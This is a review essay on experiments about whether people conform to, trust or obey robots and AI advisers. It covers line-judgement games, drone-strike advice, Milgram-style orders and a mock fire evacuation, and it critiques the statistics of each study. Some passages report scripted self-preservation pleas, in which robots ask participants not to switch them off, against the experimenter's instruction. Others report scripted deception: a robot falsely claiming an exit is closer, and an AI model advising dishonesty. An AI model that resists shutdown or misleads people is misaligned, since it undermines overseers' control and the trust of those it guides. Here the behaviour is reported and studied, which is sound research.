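The 2018 experiment gives mixed evidence about whether participants also felt pressure. On a five-point scale, those who saw the robots' first choices scored higher for pressure than the control group (2.73 against 1.6, p = .009), and those with higher scores switched more often. But no participant mentioned pressure when answering an open question about whether and why they had changed an answer because of the robots. Most (69%) wrote that the robots were clever or that a group does better than one person.

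Neither measure is very reliable. The paper describes the scale as running from 1 for "agree" to 5 for "disagree", probably by mistake, since that would reverse the result. A third of the control group said they had changed answers because of the robots, although they saw the robots' choices only after it was too late to switch.

*A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* (Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with 63 people, tried to separate informational from normative conformity by varying what participants knew. Those who received more information about the robots' answers conformed more, which the researchers count as informational conformity. Those who knew they were in the minority also conformed more than those who didn't, and they reported more pressure. People who reported more pressure conformed more often. The researchers conclude that robots cause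 both kinds of conformity.

Their evidence for informational conformity is good, since people can't learn from answers they haven't seen. The evidence for normative conformity is weaker. Someone who sees that all three robots disagree with them also learns something about the question, because three opposing opinions are better evidence than one. People may also describe plain doubt about their answer as pressure. A better test would give everyone the same information and tell half of them that the robots will never see their final answer. If the motive is purely informational, this should not change their answers.

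In the master's thesis *Active Peer Pressure in Human-Robot Interaction*, Katsila (2018) tried to create pressure more directly. The robots were wheeled machines with cameras for heads and plastic glasses over the lenses. In some sessions they told participants out loud whether they agreed, and some laughed at answers they disagreed with. Participants agreed with these robots slightly more often than with silent ones (p = .04) but did not report significantly more pressure. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 20 participants in four conditions and the analysis treats each person's answers as independent.

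On some questions, Katsila also made two of the three lines exactly the same length, so that the robots' choice could not be wrong. On one of these questions, none of the six people who had judged the lines without robots chose the line that the robots later named, while 70% of those with robots did. Some of that increase would probably have appeared even without the robots' influence. Katsila deliberately had the robots name lines that few of those six people had chosen, and an option that looks unpopular among six people is often more popular in a larger group.

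Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, separated the motives by comparing partners. The 75 participants briefly saw two red dots and had to reproduce the distance between them. They then saw a partner's estimate and could choose a final answer anywhere between the two estimates. The influence score was how far the participant moved divided by the distance between the two estimates, so someone who says 10 cm, sees 12 cm and settles on 10.5 cm scores 0.25. A third of the participants believed their partner was a person in the next room, a third an iCub robot and a third a computer, but the same algorithm produced the partner's estimates in all three groups.

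The supposed robot had the most influence, especially in the first trials. According to Zonca and colleagues, the robot's influence depended only on how competent participants thought it was, while social norms also affected the human partner's influence. This conflicts with the result of the 2021 picture game, perhaps because no robot was in the room to watch people answer. The robot's lead over the other partners is hard to interpret because only people in the robot group met their partner beforehand, when the iCub waved, greeted them and followed their faces with its gaze. A person who had done the same might also have gained influence.

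### Which questions do people trust a machine with?

If people follow machines because the machines seem competent, their influence should depend on the kind of question. Hertz and Wiese tested this in 2018 by giving people analytical and social tasks and showing them answers that supposedly came from humans, robots or computers. According to Riva and colleagues' summary, all three had about the same influence on the analytical task, but people conformed more to humans on the social task. Hertz and Wiese attribute this pattern to how well each agent seemed to suit the task.

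Riva and colleagues tested whether people follow a human or an AI more closely when the two disagree. In their first study, 156 people saw between 138 and 288 white dots for seven seconds, too briefly to count them. They then saw two estimates, labelled "human being" and "AI", before giving their own. One was always 15% too high and the other 15% too low, so neither source was closer to the truth. Participants' answers differed from the AI's estimate by an average of 26% and from the human's by 31%, as a share of their own answer (p = .012). When asked which source was more accurate, 121 chose the AI and 21 chose the human.

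People then saw the dots again without any advice. Those whose AI had overestimated gave answers 35 dots higher than their original ones, compared with 16 dots higher among those whose AI had underestimated (p = .038). The AI's advice was therefore still influencing answers a few minutes later, which fits informational conformity.

In the second study, 102 people saw pictures from Dixit, each with one concept supposedly suggested by a human and another by an AI. They rated which fitted better on an 11-point scale, with one concept at each end. Here they leaned very slightly towards the human's concept (p = .022). The average rating was 4.74 points from the human's concept and 5.26 from the AI's, about a quarter of a point from the middle of the scale.

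Both effects were small, and the design may have exaggerated them. Seeing answers labelled "human" and "AI" side by side probably makes people think about which is better at counting or interpreting pictures. People did follow robots in the other picture game, where no human offered an alternative, and Riva and colleagues note that these people thought the robots were as good at the game as they were. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a paper on advice from several AIs, cites judging emotions as a task on which people readily conform to robots. Riva and colleagues warn that their results may not last as AI improves. They published in July 2022, before most people had used a chatbot that could discuss a picture.

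People's judgement of a machine's competence may also limit the kind of influence it can have. In a 2019 experiment by Lucas and colleagues, also summarised by Riva and colleagues, participants ranked ten artworks and then discussed the ranking with an artificial agent. The agent changed their rankings when it used informational tactics, but had no effect when it used normative ones.

### A robot that encourages risk

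In *The Robot Made Me Do It* (2021), Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues tested whether a robot could make people take more risks. This was a test of compliance rather than conformity, because the robot made no choices for people to copy. The participants were 180 psychology students, who each inflated 30 balloons on a computer screen. Each pump earned a penny, and they could bank the money at any time, but if the balloon burst they lost what it had earned. A third of the students played alone. Another third played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.21 m tall, which gave the instructions and then stayed silent. For the remaining third, Pepper gave the instructions and also commented when they stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon, for example by asking "Why did you stop pumping?"

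The silent robot had no clear effect on how the students played. With the encouraging robot, the median number of pumps was 23% higher than among students who played alone, and the median number of burst balloons was 38% higher. Students with the encouraging robot also earned 20% more on average.

They earned more because the robot's advice was good. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 128, so a player who plans to stop after k pumps avoids a burst with probability (128 − k)/128 and earns k(128 − k)/128 pence on average. Average earnings are highest at 64 pumps, at 32 pence, compared with about 23 pence at 30 pumps. So Pepper was pushing people who had stopped too early towards the best strategy, although they had no way to know that.

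Hanoch and colleagues worry that the encouragement overrode students' own experience. Students who played alone pumped less after a balloon burst, while those with the encouraging robot did not. But students with the silent robot didn't cut back significantly either, so the encouragement may not have been the cause. Cutting back after bad luck was also a mistake in this game. The experiment shows that people will take more risk when a robot urges them to, but not that they will do so against their interests. No group received the same comments from a person or as text on the screen, so the robot itself may have added nothing.

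### Reversing a decision to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that following the machine made people worse off. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, every one with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, but did not tell them that the robot's opinions were random or whether any answer was right.

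In the first experiment, 135 participants met either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the second, 423 participants took part online with one of three virtual robots.

| When the robot disagreed | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants reversed their identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Participants reversed the decision to fire or withdraw | 61.9% | 66.7% |
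| Accuracy of first answers (all trials) | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people who heard the robot disagree with them ended up doing worse than chance. When the robot agreed, people almost never changed their minds. The robot's body made no difference in the first experiment, and its humanlike features made little difference in the second.

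The pattern of reversals suggests participants were looking for information. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer had been 66% confident in it, compared with 49% for those who changed it. Participants were less likely to reverse a correct answer, and more likely to follow a robot they considered intelligent. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests they took the task seriously.

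Still, the high reversal rates may not carry over to a real mission, because nobody's life depended on the answer. Pusceddu and colleagues, in their paper on two robots that disagree, cite a 2017 study by Sembroski and colleagues in which people followed a robot's advice mainly when they thought little depended on it. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble how armies identify targets, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise. They also did not test a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a human stranger.

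*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, suggests otherwise. It compared robot and human advisers on ethical decisions in a military setting. Participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and one wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives.

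The two studies used different tasks. One involved remembering a symbol, which a camera can do well, and Holbrook's robot said it was programmed to process images. The other involved deciding whom to sacrifice, the sort of question on which people doubt a machine's competence. But these comments are the reasons people gave, while the drone experiments recorded what people did, and people don't always notice when advice has influenced them.

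### Conformity, or sensible use of advice?

Most of these results fit the informational view, which raises the question of whether people were wrong to follow the machine. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person is right with probability h, a machine is right with probability m, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the machine is m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)], which is above one half whenever m is greater than h. Anyone who thinks the machine is more accurate should therefore switch to its answer whenever they disagree.

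In the second drone experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Given that belief, switching in two-thirds of disagreements was cautious. Their mistake was believing that the robot was better than they were. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have corrected this belief, since a robot that disagrees half the time looks faulty. But the fault would have been hard to notice, because two independent judges who are each right 72% of the time disagree on 40% of questions, or about five trials in 12, and the robot disagreed on about six.

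The same reasoning applies to the three MyKeepons. If each player picks the better of two cards 60% of the time, independently of the others, then three robots that agree against one person are right 69% of the time. If all three run the same program, their agreement counts as only one opinion, and they are right 50% of the time. Participants could not know which was true, and the different voices and clothes encouraged them to count three opinions.

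People can also trust a machine too little. In Zonca and colleagues' experiment, participants' estimates of the distance were off by about 20% on average, and their partner's by 10%. If such errors are independent and unbiased, the most accurate way to combine the two estimates is to give the partner's about 80% of the weight. But participants rated themselves as slightly more accurate than their partner, whichever partner they had.

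A clearer case of overtrust comes from *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, in which people and a humanoid robot took turns picking bricks of different values. On the first move of one game, participants could see a brick of the highest possible value, but the robot indicated another brick that they could not see. The hidden brick could not be worth more, yet people chose it around 30% of the time. The researchers attribute this mainly to overtrust but accept that some people may have been trying to be nice to the robot, which would be the kind of social response that the CASA hypothesis predicts.

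To separate conformity from sensible use of advice, researchers need a condition in which people know how accurate the machine is. They could repeat the drone experiment after showing one group that the robot had been right in 50 of its last 100 cases, and another group that it had been right in 90. When the robot disagreed with a person who is right 72% of the time, it would be right in 28% of cases in the first group and 78% in the second. Someone who only wants the right answer should therefore never switch in the first group and always switch in the second. If people in the first group still switched more often than people who got no advice, something other than the robot's information would be influencing them. Repeating the test with a human adviser who had the same record would show whether that influence depended on the adviser being a machine.

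The 2018 picture game came closest to this, because participants learned after every round whether the robots had been right. Many stopped following robots that had misled them, as people do with an adviser whose quality they are still judging.

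## Will people obey a robot or an AI that gives orders?

Many people will obey a robot that orders them to carry on with something they want to stop, though usually fewer than obey a person. In experiments with dull work, between 38% and 63% of participants kept going when a robot gave the orders, compared with 75% or more when a person did. In an experiment modelled on Milgram's, participants obeyed a robot and a professor equally, but the groups were too small to show that the two had equal authority. A human researcher introduced the robot in most of these experiments, so participants may have been obeying the researcher.

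Obeying an order needs a different explanation from following advice. People who take a machine's advice want the right answer and think the machine may have it. Someone who receives an unwelcome order already knows what they would rather do, so their response should depend more on whether they think the machine has a right to give the order.

### Renaming files for a robot

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) used a task that people would want to quit but that could not hurt anyone. The researchers had participants at the University of Manitoba rename image files by hand, changing each extension from .jpg to .png. The batches grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and finally 5,000. Participants thought they were producing data for a machine-learning system, and the researchers told them three times that they could stop whenever they felt they had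 done enough. Half had a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat as their experimenter, and the other half had a Nao, the small humanoid robot that failed to sway adults in the line experiments.

Participants who tried to stop first heard "Please continue. We need more data." If they insisted on stopping, the prods became firmer, up to "The experiment requires that you continue." With the human experimenter, 86% of participants stayed for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the robot.

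In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?*, two of the researchers describe how participants reasoned with the robot and proposed compromises, and how many pointed out that they were free to leave but carried on anyway. Some said afterwards that the robot might have been broken. Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that people also complained more crudely to the robot than to the man, sometimes swearing at it. In this Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controlled the robot, which seemed to act by itself. The operator improvised some of its replies, which probably made it more convincing to argue with.

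The 40-point gap between the man and the robot is imprecise. The percentages match 12 of 14 people and 6 of 13, and with groups of that size the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 72 points. The experiment also had no group that did the task without prods. Some people might have renamed files for 80 minutes with nobody urging them on, or with the same four sentences shown on the screen, so we can't tell how much of the 46% was due to the robot.

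### Other robots and other dull tasks

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, compared the Nao with other machines. With a disc-shaped Roomba robot, 38% of participants continued to the end, and with a robot that looked like a computer server, 50% did. The rates for the human and the Nao are identical to those from 2013, so they probably come from the same participants rather than a replication. The researchers found that the robot's body had no effect on obedience, and that it made no clear difference whether participants thought the robot was acting by itself or under remote control. They suggest that the authority people see in a robot matters more. But an earlier report on the three machines had only 32 participants, so the researchers could have detected only a very large effect of the body.

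A Polish replication, *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller gap between human and robot, with 63% obeying the robot and 75% the human. It used Pepper, which is about twice as tall as a Nao. Pepper's height may have helped, although the earlier studies that *A Matter of Height* (2025) reviews had mixed results on whether people respond better to tall robots or short ones. An experiment would also need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap.

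The participants who stayed with Pepper may not have fully obeyed it. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* reports that people renamed an average of 355 files under the human and 224 under the robot. Working slowly may have been a quiet way of resisting, as when Milgram's participants tried to help the learner by stressing the right answer. The robot may also have distracted people, or they may have felt less watched.

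*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) measured how long people kept working at a tedious task when a coach urged them to continue. Participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images, and the coach began urging them on when they said they were finished. In the first study, 60 civilians had a human, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba as coach, either in the room or on video. They continued for an average of 21.5 minutes with the human and less than 10 with the robots. In the second study, which used people from a military culture with a strict chain of command, the averages were 27.6 minutes for the human and 8 to 11 for the robots. The military group continued longer than the civilians for the human coach but not for the robots, which suggests that the habit of obeying orders did not carry over to machines.

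The coaches' urging was partly good advice, because a test followed the practice and people need several hundred images to master the task. Those who continued may have wanted to do well on the test, so their persistence is weaker evidence of obedience than the file-renaming experiments.

### Ten shock buttons

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot*, tested whether people would hurt someone on a robot's orders, using the shortened Milgram procedure that stops at 150 volts. A professor gave the orders to 20 participants and a humanoid robot gave them to another 20. In each group, 18 of the 20 participants (90%) pressed all ten buttons on the shock generator. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who disobeyed the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who disobeyed the robot both stopped at button 8.

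The robot and the professor had the same 90% obedience rate, but with only 20 people per group, the robot's true rate could be well below the professor's. The standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/20 + 0.9 × 0.1/20), or about 9.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly plus or minus 19 points. If only 12 people had obeyed the robot instead of 18, the difference would still not have been significant on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples (p = .065). Narrowing the margin to ten points would take about 70 people per group.

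The interval excludes a gap as large as the 40 points observed in Manitoba, at least for this procedure. But the Manitoba estimate is so imprecise that the true gap could be 10 or 15 points in both experiments, so their results are compatible.

A difference would also be hard to see because almost everybody obeys in this procedure. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches in the standard condition. When 90% obey, an authority can become much less influential before many people refuse. A more sensitive test would use a task that half of participants refuse to continue when a human gives the orders.

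Participants may also have doubted that a university would let a robot order real shocks, in which case they had little reason to disobey. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes a procedure that avoids this problem because participants give real shocks to another person and know exactly what is happening. A robot could give the orders in that procedure.

### A robot guarding a door

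Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney tried to keep the experimenter out of sight. On two Sunday afternoons, they placed a PR2, a large two-armed robot, in front of one of the main exits of a public building. They had not recruited the people who approached or told them about the robot. It said that the exit was closed and told them to use the other one, 30 metres away, although anyone could walk round the robot and leave.

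In a preliminary version, the robot spoke and held a sign saying that the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78%) went to the other exit. In the main experiment, it had no sign but raised its body and opened its arms at anyone who kept approaching, and 29 of 48 people (60%) obeyed. People rated this behaviour as more aggressive, but it did not make the robot more effective. It may even have made people less likely to obey, though the drop could be due to chance (p = .08), and the missing sign may have mattered more than the gestures.

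Using the other exit is only weak evidence of obedience, because people who believe a door is closed have a good reason to use another one, whoever tells them. The detour was also short, and no human guard gave the same instruction for comparison. The 40% who walked past a large robot telling them to stop may be more informative.

### Giving a robot power over people

Researchers disagree about whether formal power gives a robot more influence. Hou, Lee and Jung (2023), in *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, conclude that a robot in power can influence decisions more than a human can. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants worked with a human and a robot, and whichever had authority influenced them more.

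Saunderson and Nejat found the opposite in Toronto in 2021, when people followed a robot's suggestions more if it was an assistant than if it was in charge. The robot, Pepper, made suggestions to 32 people during memory and attention tasks. It was the experimenter for some participants and a human experimenter's assistant for the others. When Pepper was the experimenter, the human researcher was not in the room, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, think the robot's power to punish backfired. That fits Jois and Wagner's finding that people were less willing to comply with punishments when a robot administered them.

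In *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the mixed results to legitimacy, meaning whether people accept that the leader ought to have its power. They ran three preregistered experiments with 431 people in total. In the first two, they gave either a robot or a human control over final decisions and bonuses, and varied whether the leader's competence or a fair procedure seemed to justify that power. Participants complied more with a robot when its power seemed justified. In the third experiment, people saw a robot leader as less legitimate than a human one, and this statistically accounted for their lower compliance with the robot.

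Legitimacy matters for human authorities too. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of Milgram's conditions and found that the experimenter's legitimacy was one of eight factors that affected obedience. But Cao and colleagues' experiments test obedience less directly than Milgram's. Participants worked online with a virtual robot and made decisions under uncertainty, and they were not given an order that they had strong reasons to refuse. A fair procedure is also a cleaner test of legitimacy than competence, the other justification, because a leader's competence is a reason to trust its judgement whether or not it has power.

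### When the machine is the victim

Papers on obedience to robots often cite experiments in which the machine gives no orders. In 2006, Slater and colleagues had people give electric shocks to a computer-generated woman in a virtual version of Milgram's experiment. The participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real, but those who could see and hear her reacted with stress, as if she were real. The orders came from a human experimenter, so the experiment shows how people react to harming a virtual character, not whether they obey one.

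The same applies to Bartneck and colleagues' 2007 experiment with an iCat robot. Participants played a game with the robot, and the experimenter then asked them to switch it off, which would erase its memories and personality. They all obeyed the experimenter, though they hesitated almost three times as long if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable.

In later experiments, the robot itself asked people not to switch it off. In 2018, Horstmann and colleagues found that about a third of people left a robot on when it protested, though the experimenter had only said that they could switch it off if they liked. Őrsi and colleagues instead instructed 106 people at the start to switch the robot off at the end, so its request contradicted their instructions. When it asked them not to, 33% left it on. People who felt tense or uncomfortable about the request were more likely to grant it. They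 may have acted out of sympathy or embarrassment, neither of which implies that they saw the robot as an authority.

### Software that gives orders or advises cheating

An AI may not need a physical body to get people to do unpleasant things. In a 2019 experiment by Schneeberger and colleagues, either an animated character or a human on video chat told participants to perform up to 18 increasingly stressful and embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% of each group completed all the tasks, and the two groups reported similar stress and shame. The experiment comes closer to testing obedience than most research on software does, because participants had an obvious reason to refuse.

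Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, studied whether advice affects cheating. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, knowing that some results paid more than others. Beforehand, they read advice that encouraged honesty or dishonesty, written either by people or by an AI language model. Advice to be dishonest increased lying, but advice to be honest did not reduce it. AI and human advice had similar effects, whether or not participants were told which they were reading.

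This shows people following advice, and the advice suited their interests. People who lied about the die earned more money, whereas Milgram's participants carried on with something that distressed them. The AI may have given people an excuse to do what they were already tempted to do. They might still refuse an AI's order to do something unpleasant for no reward.

It is hard to find experiments in which a current chatbot orders people to do something they want to refuse. The robots and characters in the older studies had limited scripts or hidden operators, whereas a chatbot can now answer objections by itself. That might make a chatbot more persuasive, but not necessarily give it more authority. In Burger's research with human experimenters, the prod that most resembled an order worked worst.

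### Are people obeying the researcher behind the robot?

People who obey a robot in a laboratory may be obeying the researchers who put it there, just as people who obey a ticket barrier are obeying the company that installed it. *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, by Chang, Rea and colleagues, makes this objection to the main experiments with robot experimenters and coaches, in which a human first had to introduce the robot in that role. The paper also cites an android modelled on a famous Japanese professor, which got people to shred documents and take a USB key from a hidden box. The effect depended on participants knowing what the professor had achieved.

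Some of the Manitoba participants had the human researchers in mind. Several seemed nervous or guilty when the robot announced that it was telling the head of the study that the session had ended. One said "No! Don't tell him that!", then apologised and insisted that they had not wanted to stop the research. Cormier and colleagues suggest, in a passage quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, that people may transfer the robot's authority to a person. The researchers had also said that they were helping the engineering department test the robot's intelligence, so participants could have put up with its demands as a favour to its makers.

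The same university was behind both the robot and the actor, so its authority cannot explain why fewer people obeyed the robot, though the man in the lab coat may have been a more convincing representative of the university. That authority could still explain why 46% obeyed the robot at all.

Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, tested whether the university matters when a human gives the orders. They ran the shortened Milgram procedure inside and outside a university, and described it as either scientific or marketing research. Neither change significantly affected obedience. This counts against the idea that participants obey out of respect for universities or science. It does not rule out borrowed authority, because someone still recruited the participants and took charge of the session. It also does not show that a robot would keep its influence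 without the university's involvement.

Experiments in which a robot and a human make conflicting requests are more informative. In Őrsi and colleagues' study, the third of participants who left the robot on did so against the experimenter's instruction, so they probably weren't deferring to the experimenter, unless they took the robot's plea as part of the test. The other two-thirds followed the experimenter's instruction. *Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hou, Cheon and Jung, 2024) describes a similar result from Sembroski and colleagues, whose participants usually followed a human's instruction over a robot's. They followed the robot when they saw it as a member of their own group and the human had little authority.

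These results suggest that robots have some influence of their own, but that most of the obedience in laboratories depends on human backing. Robots would often have that backing in practice too. For example, a robot supervisor in a warehouse would have the employer's backing, and workers could lose their jobs for ignoring it. The experiments are therefore relevant to such cases, but they are a poor guide to how people would respond to a robot or chatbot that gives orders on nobody's behalf.

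Chang and colleagues tried to make a robot seem authoritative without any such backing. They showed 942 people videos of a Pepper robot making requests. In some, it behaved in ways that suggested unusual abilities or a hidden human operator, such as holding an open-ended conversation and noticing people without looking at them. The analysis indicated that this behaviour increased compliance even though viewers rated the robot as having less authority. But if viewers suspected that a person was controlling it, they may again have been responding to a human.

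A better test would vary the source of the order separately from the researcher's backing for it. Researchers could repeat the file-renaming task with prods from a person, a robot or plain text on a screen. For each source, the lead researcher would tell some participants to follow the prods and tell others that they could ignore the prods, which were not part of the study. If participants obeyed the robot more than the text only when the researcher backed it, the robot's authority probably came from the researcher.

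Researchers could also test obedience after the experiment is over, when participants no longer owe them anything. Once the researchers have paid the participants and left, a robot in the corridor could order people to go back and rename another hundred files. For comparison, a human stranger could give the same order.

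## Why did people follow an unreliable robot in a simulated fire?

In an experiment published in 2016, 26 people in a smoky building followed a robot to a back exit, although half of them had just seen it get lost on the way to a meeting room. They probably followed because the robot was the most obvious guidance in sight and seemed to be built for emergencies, but they may also have thought the study required it. In a virtual version of the emergency, where a sign showed another way out and the instructions allowed any route, most people ignored a robot that had guided them badly.

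A robot that points to an exit gives both advice and instructions. People may follow it because they think it knows the way, or because they think it is in charge.

### A mock fire at Georgia Tech

Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and three colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) reported the experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and did not tell them there would be an emergency. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers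 more than humans?*, the researchers said they were also testing how well the robot could guide people to a room.

A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It took some participants straight to the meeting room. With others, it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before going to the right one. Once the participant was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.

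Participants who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, which now had bright red lights and was pointing with its white arms to an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

In the main experiment, the robot guided 13 people efficiently and 13 badly, according to Wagner's later slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. All 26 followed it to the back exit. The researchers had expected the 13 it had guided badly to ignore it.

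### What 26 out of 26 can show

A small group can be unanimous partly by luck. If each person follows the robot with probability p, the chance that all 26 do is p²⁶. The exact 95% lower bound on p is the value that makes this chance 2.5%, which is the 26th root of 0.025, or about 87%. For the 13 people who had seen the robot guide them badly, the bound is the 13th root of 0.025, or about 75%.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that most people in this situation follow even a robot that has just guided them badly, but much weaker evidence that the bad guidance made no difference. If it had cut the share who follow from 100% to 90%, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance that all 13 people followed. The difference between the groups would have been significant on Fisher's exact test only if at least five of the 13 had refused.

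People may also have trusted the robot less after it got lost, but still followed it. When everyone follows, researchers can't detect a moderate loss of trust from behavior alone.

Everyone in the emergency had a robot, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have found the back exit by themselves. Probably few would have, because evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through, as Wagner points out in his slides. The experiment also didn't test a human guide or an illuminated arrow, either of which might have drawn all 26 people to the back exit too.

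### When the robot failed during the emergency

The other 16 volunteers were in three exploratory conditions. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter told participants that it had broken down. According to Georgia Tech, people still followed its directions in the emergency. The slides don't give the size of this group, but subtracting the other groups from the 42 volunteers leaves five. Even if all five followed the robot, the exact 95% confidence interval for the proportion who would follow it would extend down to 48%.

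In another condition, which the slides call "Immobilized Robot", five people faced a robot that failed during the emergency. In the last condition, the robot directed six people towards a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit. At least four of the six did not leave the way they had come in.

That result is easy to overstate, because people who did not use the entrance did not necessarily go into the dark room. Georgia Tech reports that some of them followed the robot's directions, and others may have waited. The sample was also so small that four out of six is compatible with a true share anywhere from 22% to 96%.

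The researchers wrote that errors during the emergency were the only thing they found that stopped people from following the robot. Such an error is direct evidence that the robot's current directions are wrong, whereas getting lost on the way to a meeting room is evidence about a different task. A reader of *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, Schneier's (2016) post about the experiment on his security blog, argued that a machine labelled as an emergency guide might do its main job well even if it was bad at finding meeting rooms. The reader suggested a test with two emergencies, in which the robot misleads people in the first.

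### In virtual buildings, one mistake was often enough

The same team had run a similar test on screen. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes one experiment with 106 online workers and another with 129. Participants had to escape from two virtual mazes, and before each one they chose whether to have a robot guide them. Some could win a bonus for getting out quickly, while others had to imagine that they would die if they were too slow.

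An efficient robot reached the exit within 30 seconds. One that took a roundabout route needed up to 90 seconds, and a third drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. Self-reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed poorly. People who said they trusted the robot also tended to choose it as a guide (a correlation of 0.745, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

The researchers had chosen errors that people would notice. In pilot tests, they tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. They dropped this and several other failures because participants took too long to realise that anything was wrong, or never did. The fall in trust therefore applies to obvious errors, and people may keep following a robot whose mistakes are harder to see.

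Robinette, Howard and Wagner's *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015) used a virtual office, a setup much more like the mock fire. A robot led participants to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through and around another room. A message then told them that there was a fire and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly. They had 30 seconds. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about the same distance away.

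Of the 56 people whose robot had taken the direct route, 71% followed it in the emergency, compared with 24% of the 58 whose robot had taken the detour. Chance cannot explain the difference between that 24% and the result in the real building, where 13 out of 13 people followed a robot after bad guidance. If the true rate were 24%, the probability of that result would be about one in 100 million.

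### An apology at the right moment

The 2015 study mainly examined how a robot can regain trust. In the remaining groups, the robot always took the detour, and in most of them it then showed a message in a speech bubble. Some people saw an apology or a promise to do better as soon as they reached the meeting room, and others saw one during the emergency.

The early messages had no significant effect, but the late ones raised the share of people who followed the robot to about the level seen with the efficient robot. The statement "This exit is closer", shown during the emergency, had a similar effect, although the exit was no closer than the marked one. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so the messages probably did more than draw attention to the robot.

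Robinette and colleagues conclude that the timing of a robot's promise or apology is critical. The evidence supports this well for promises, since the late promise worked significantly better than the early one (p = .003). Only the late apology clearly worked better than no message, but the difference between the late and early apologies was not significant (p = .089).

The estimated effect of the messages may also be too high. The researchers excluded the 29% of participants who could not recall what the robot had said, which left 319 people. The two main control groups had no message to recall, so inattentive people could remain in them. The people left in the message groups had probably paid more attention to the robot than those in the control groups.

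The researchers suggest that a promise to do better "next time" is weak because there may be no next time, while a promise about "this time" applies to the current decision. The exploratory conditions in the mock fire fit that idea. In both studies, the robot's behavior during the emergency seemed to matter more than what people had learned about it a few minutes earlier.

### Why was the real building different?

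In both the virtual office and the mock fire, people walked to a meeting room and then faced an emergency. The objection that guiding someone to a room and guiding them out of an emergency are different jobs applies equally to both experiments, so it can't explain why bad guidance mattered so much more in the virtual office.

According to Georgia Tech, the researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure whom people were more likely to trust under time pressure. Real smoke and a real alarm may make it harder for people to think about the robot's record than a message on a screen does. But according to Wagner's slides, participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their confusion rose noticeably. Confusion could make people follow a robot even if they aren't afraid.

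If participants thought the fire was fake, following the robot would have seemed safe. The Christian Science Monitor lists this among the explanations in the 2016 paper, along with politeness, students' trust in technology and a belief that they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because people at home on their computers were in no danger, and most of them stopped following the robot after the detour. Something in the building must also have made it natural to follow.

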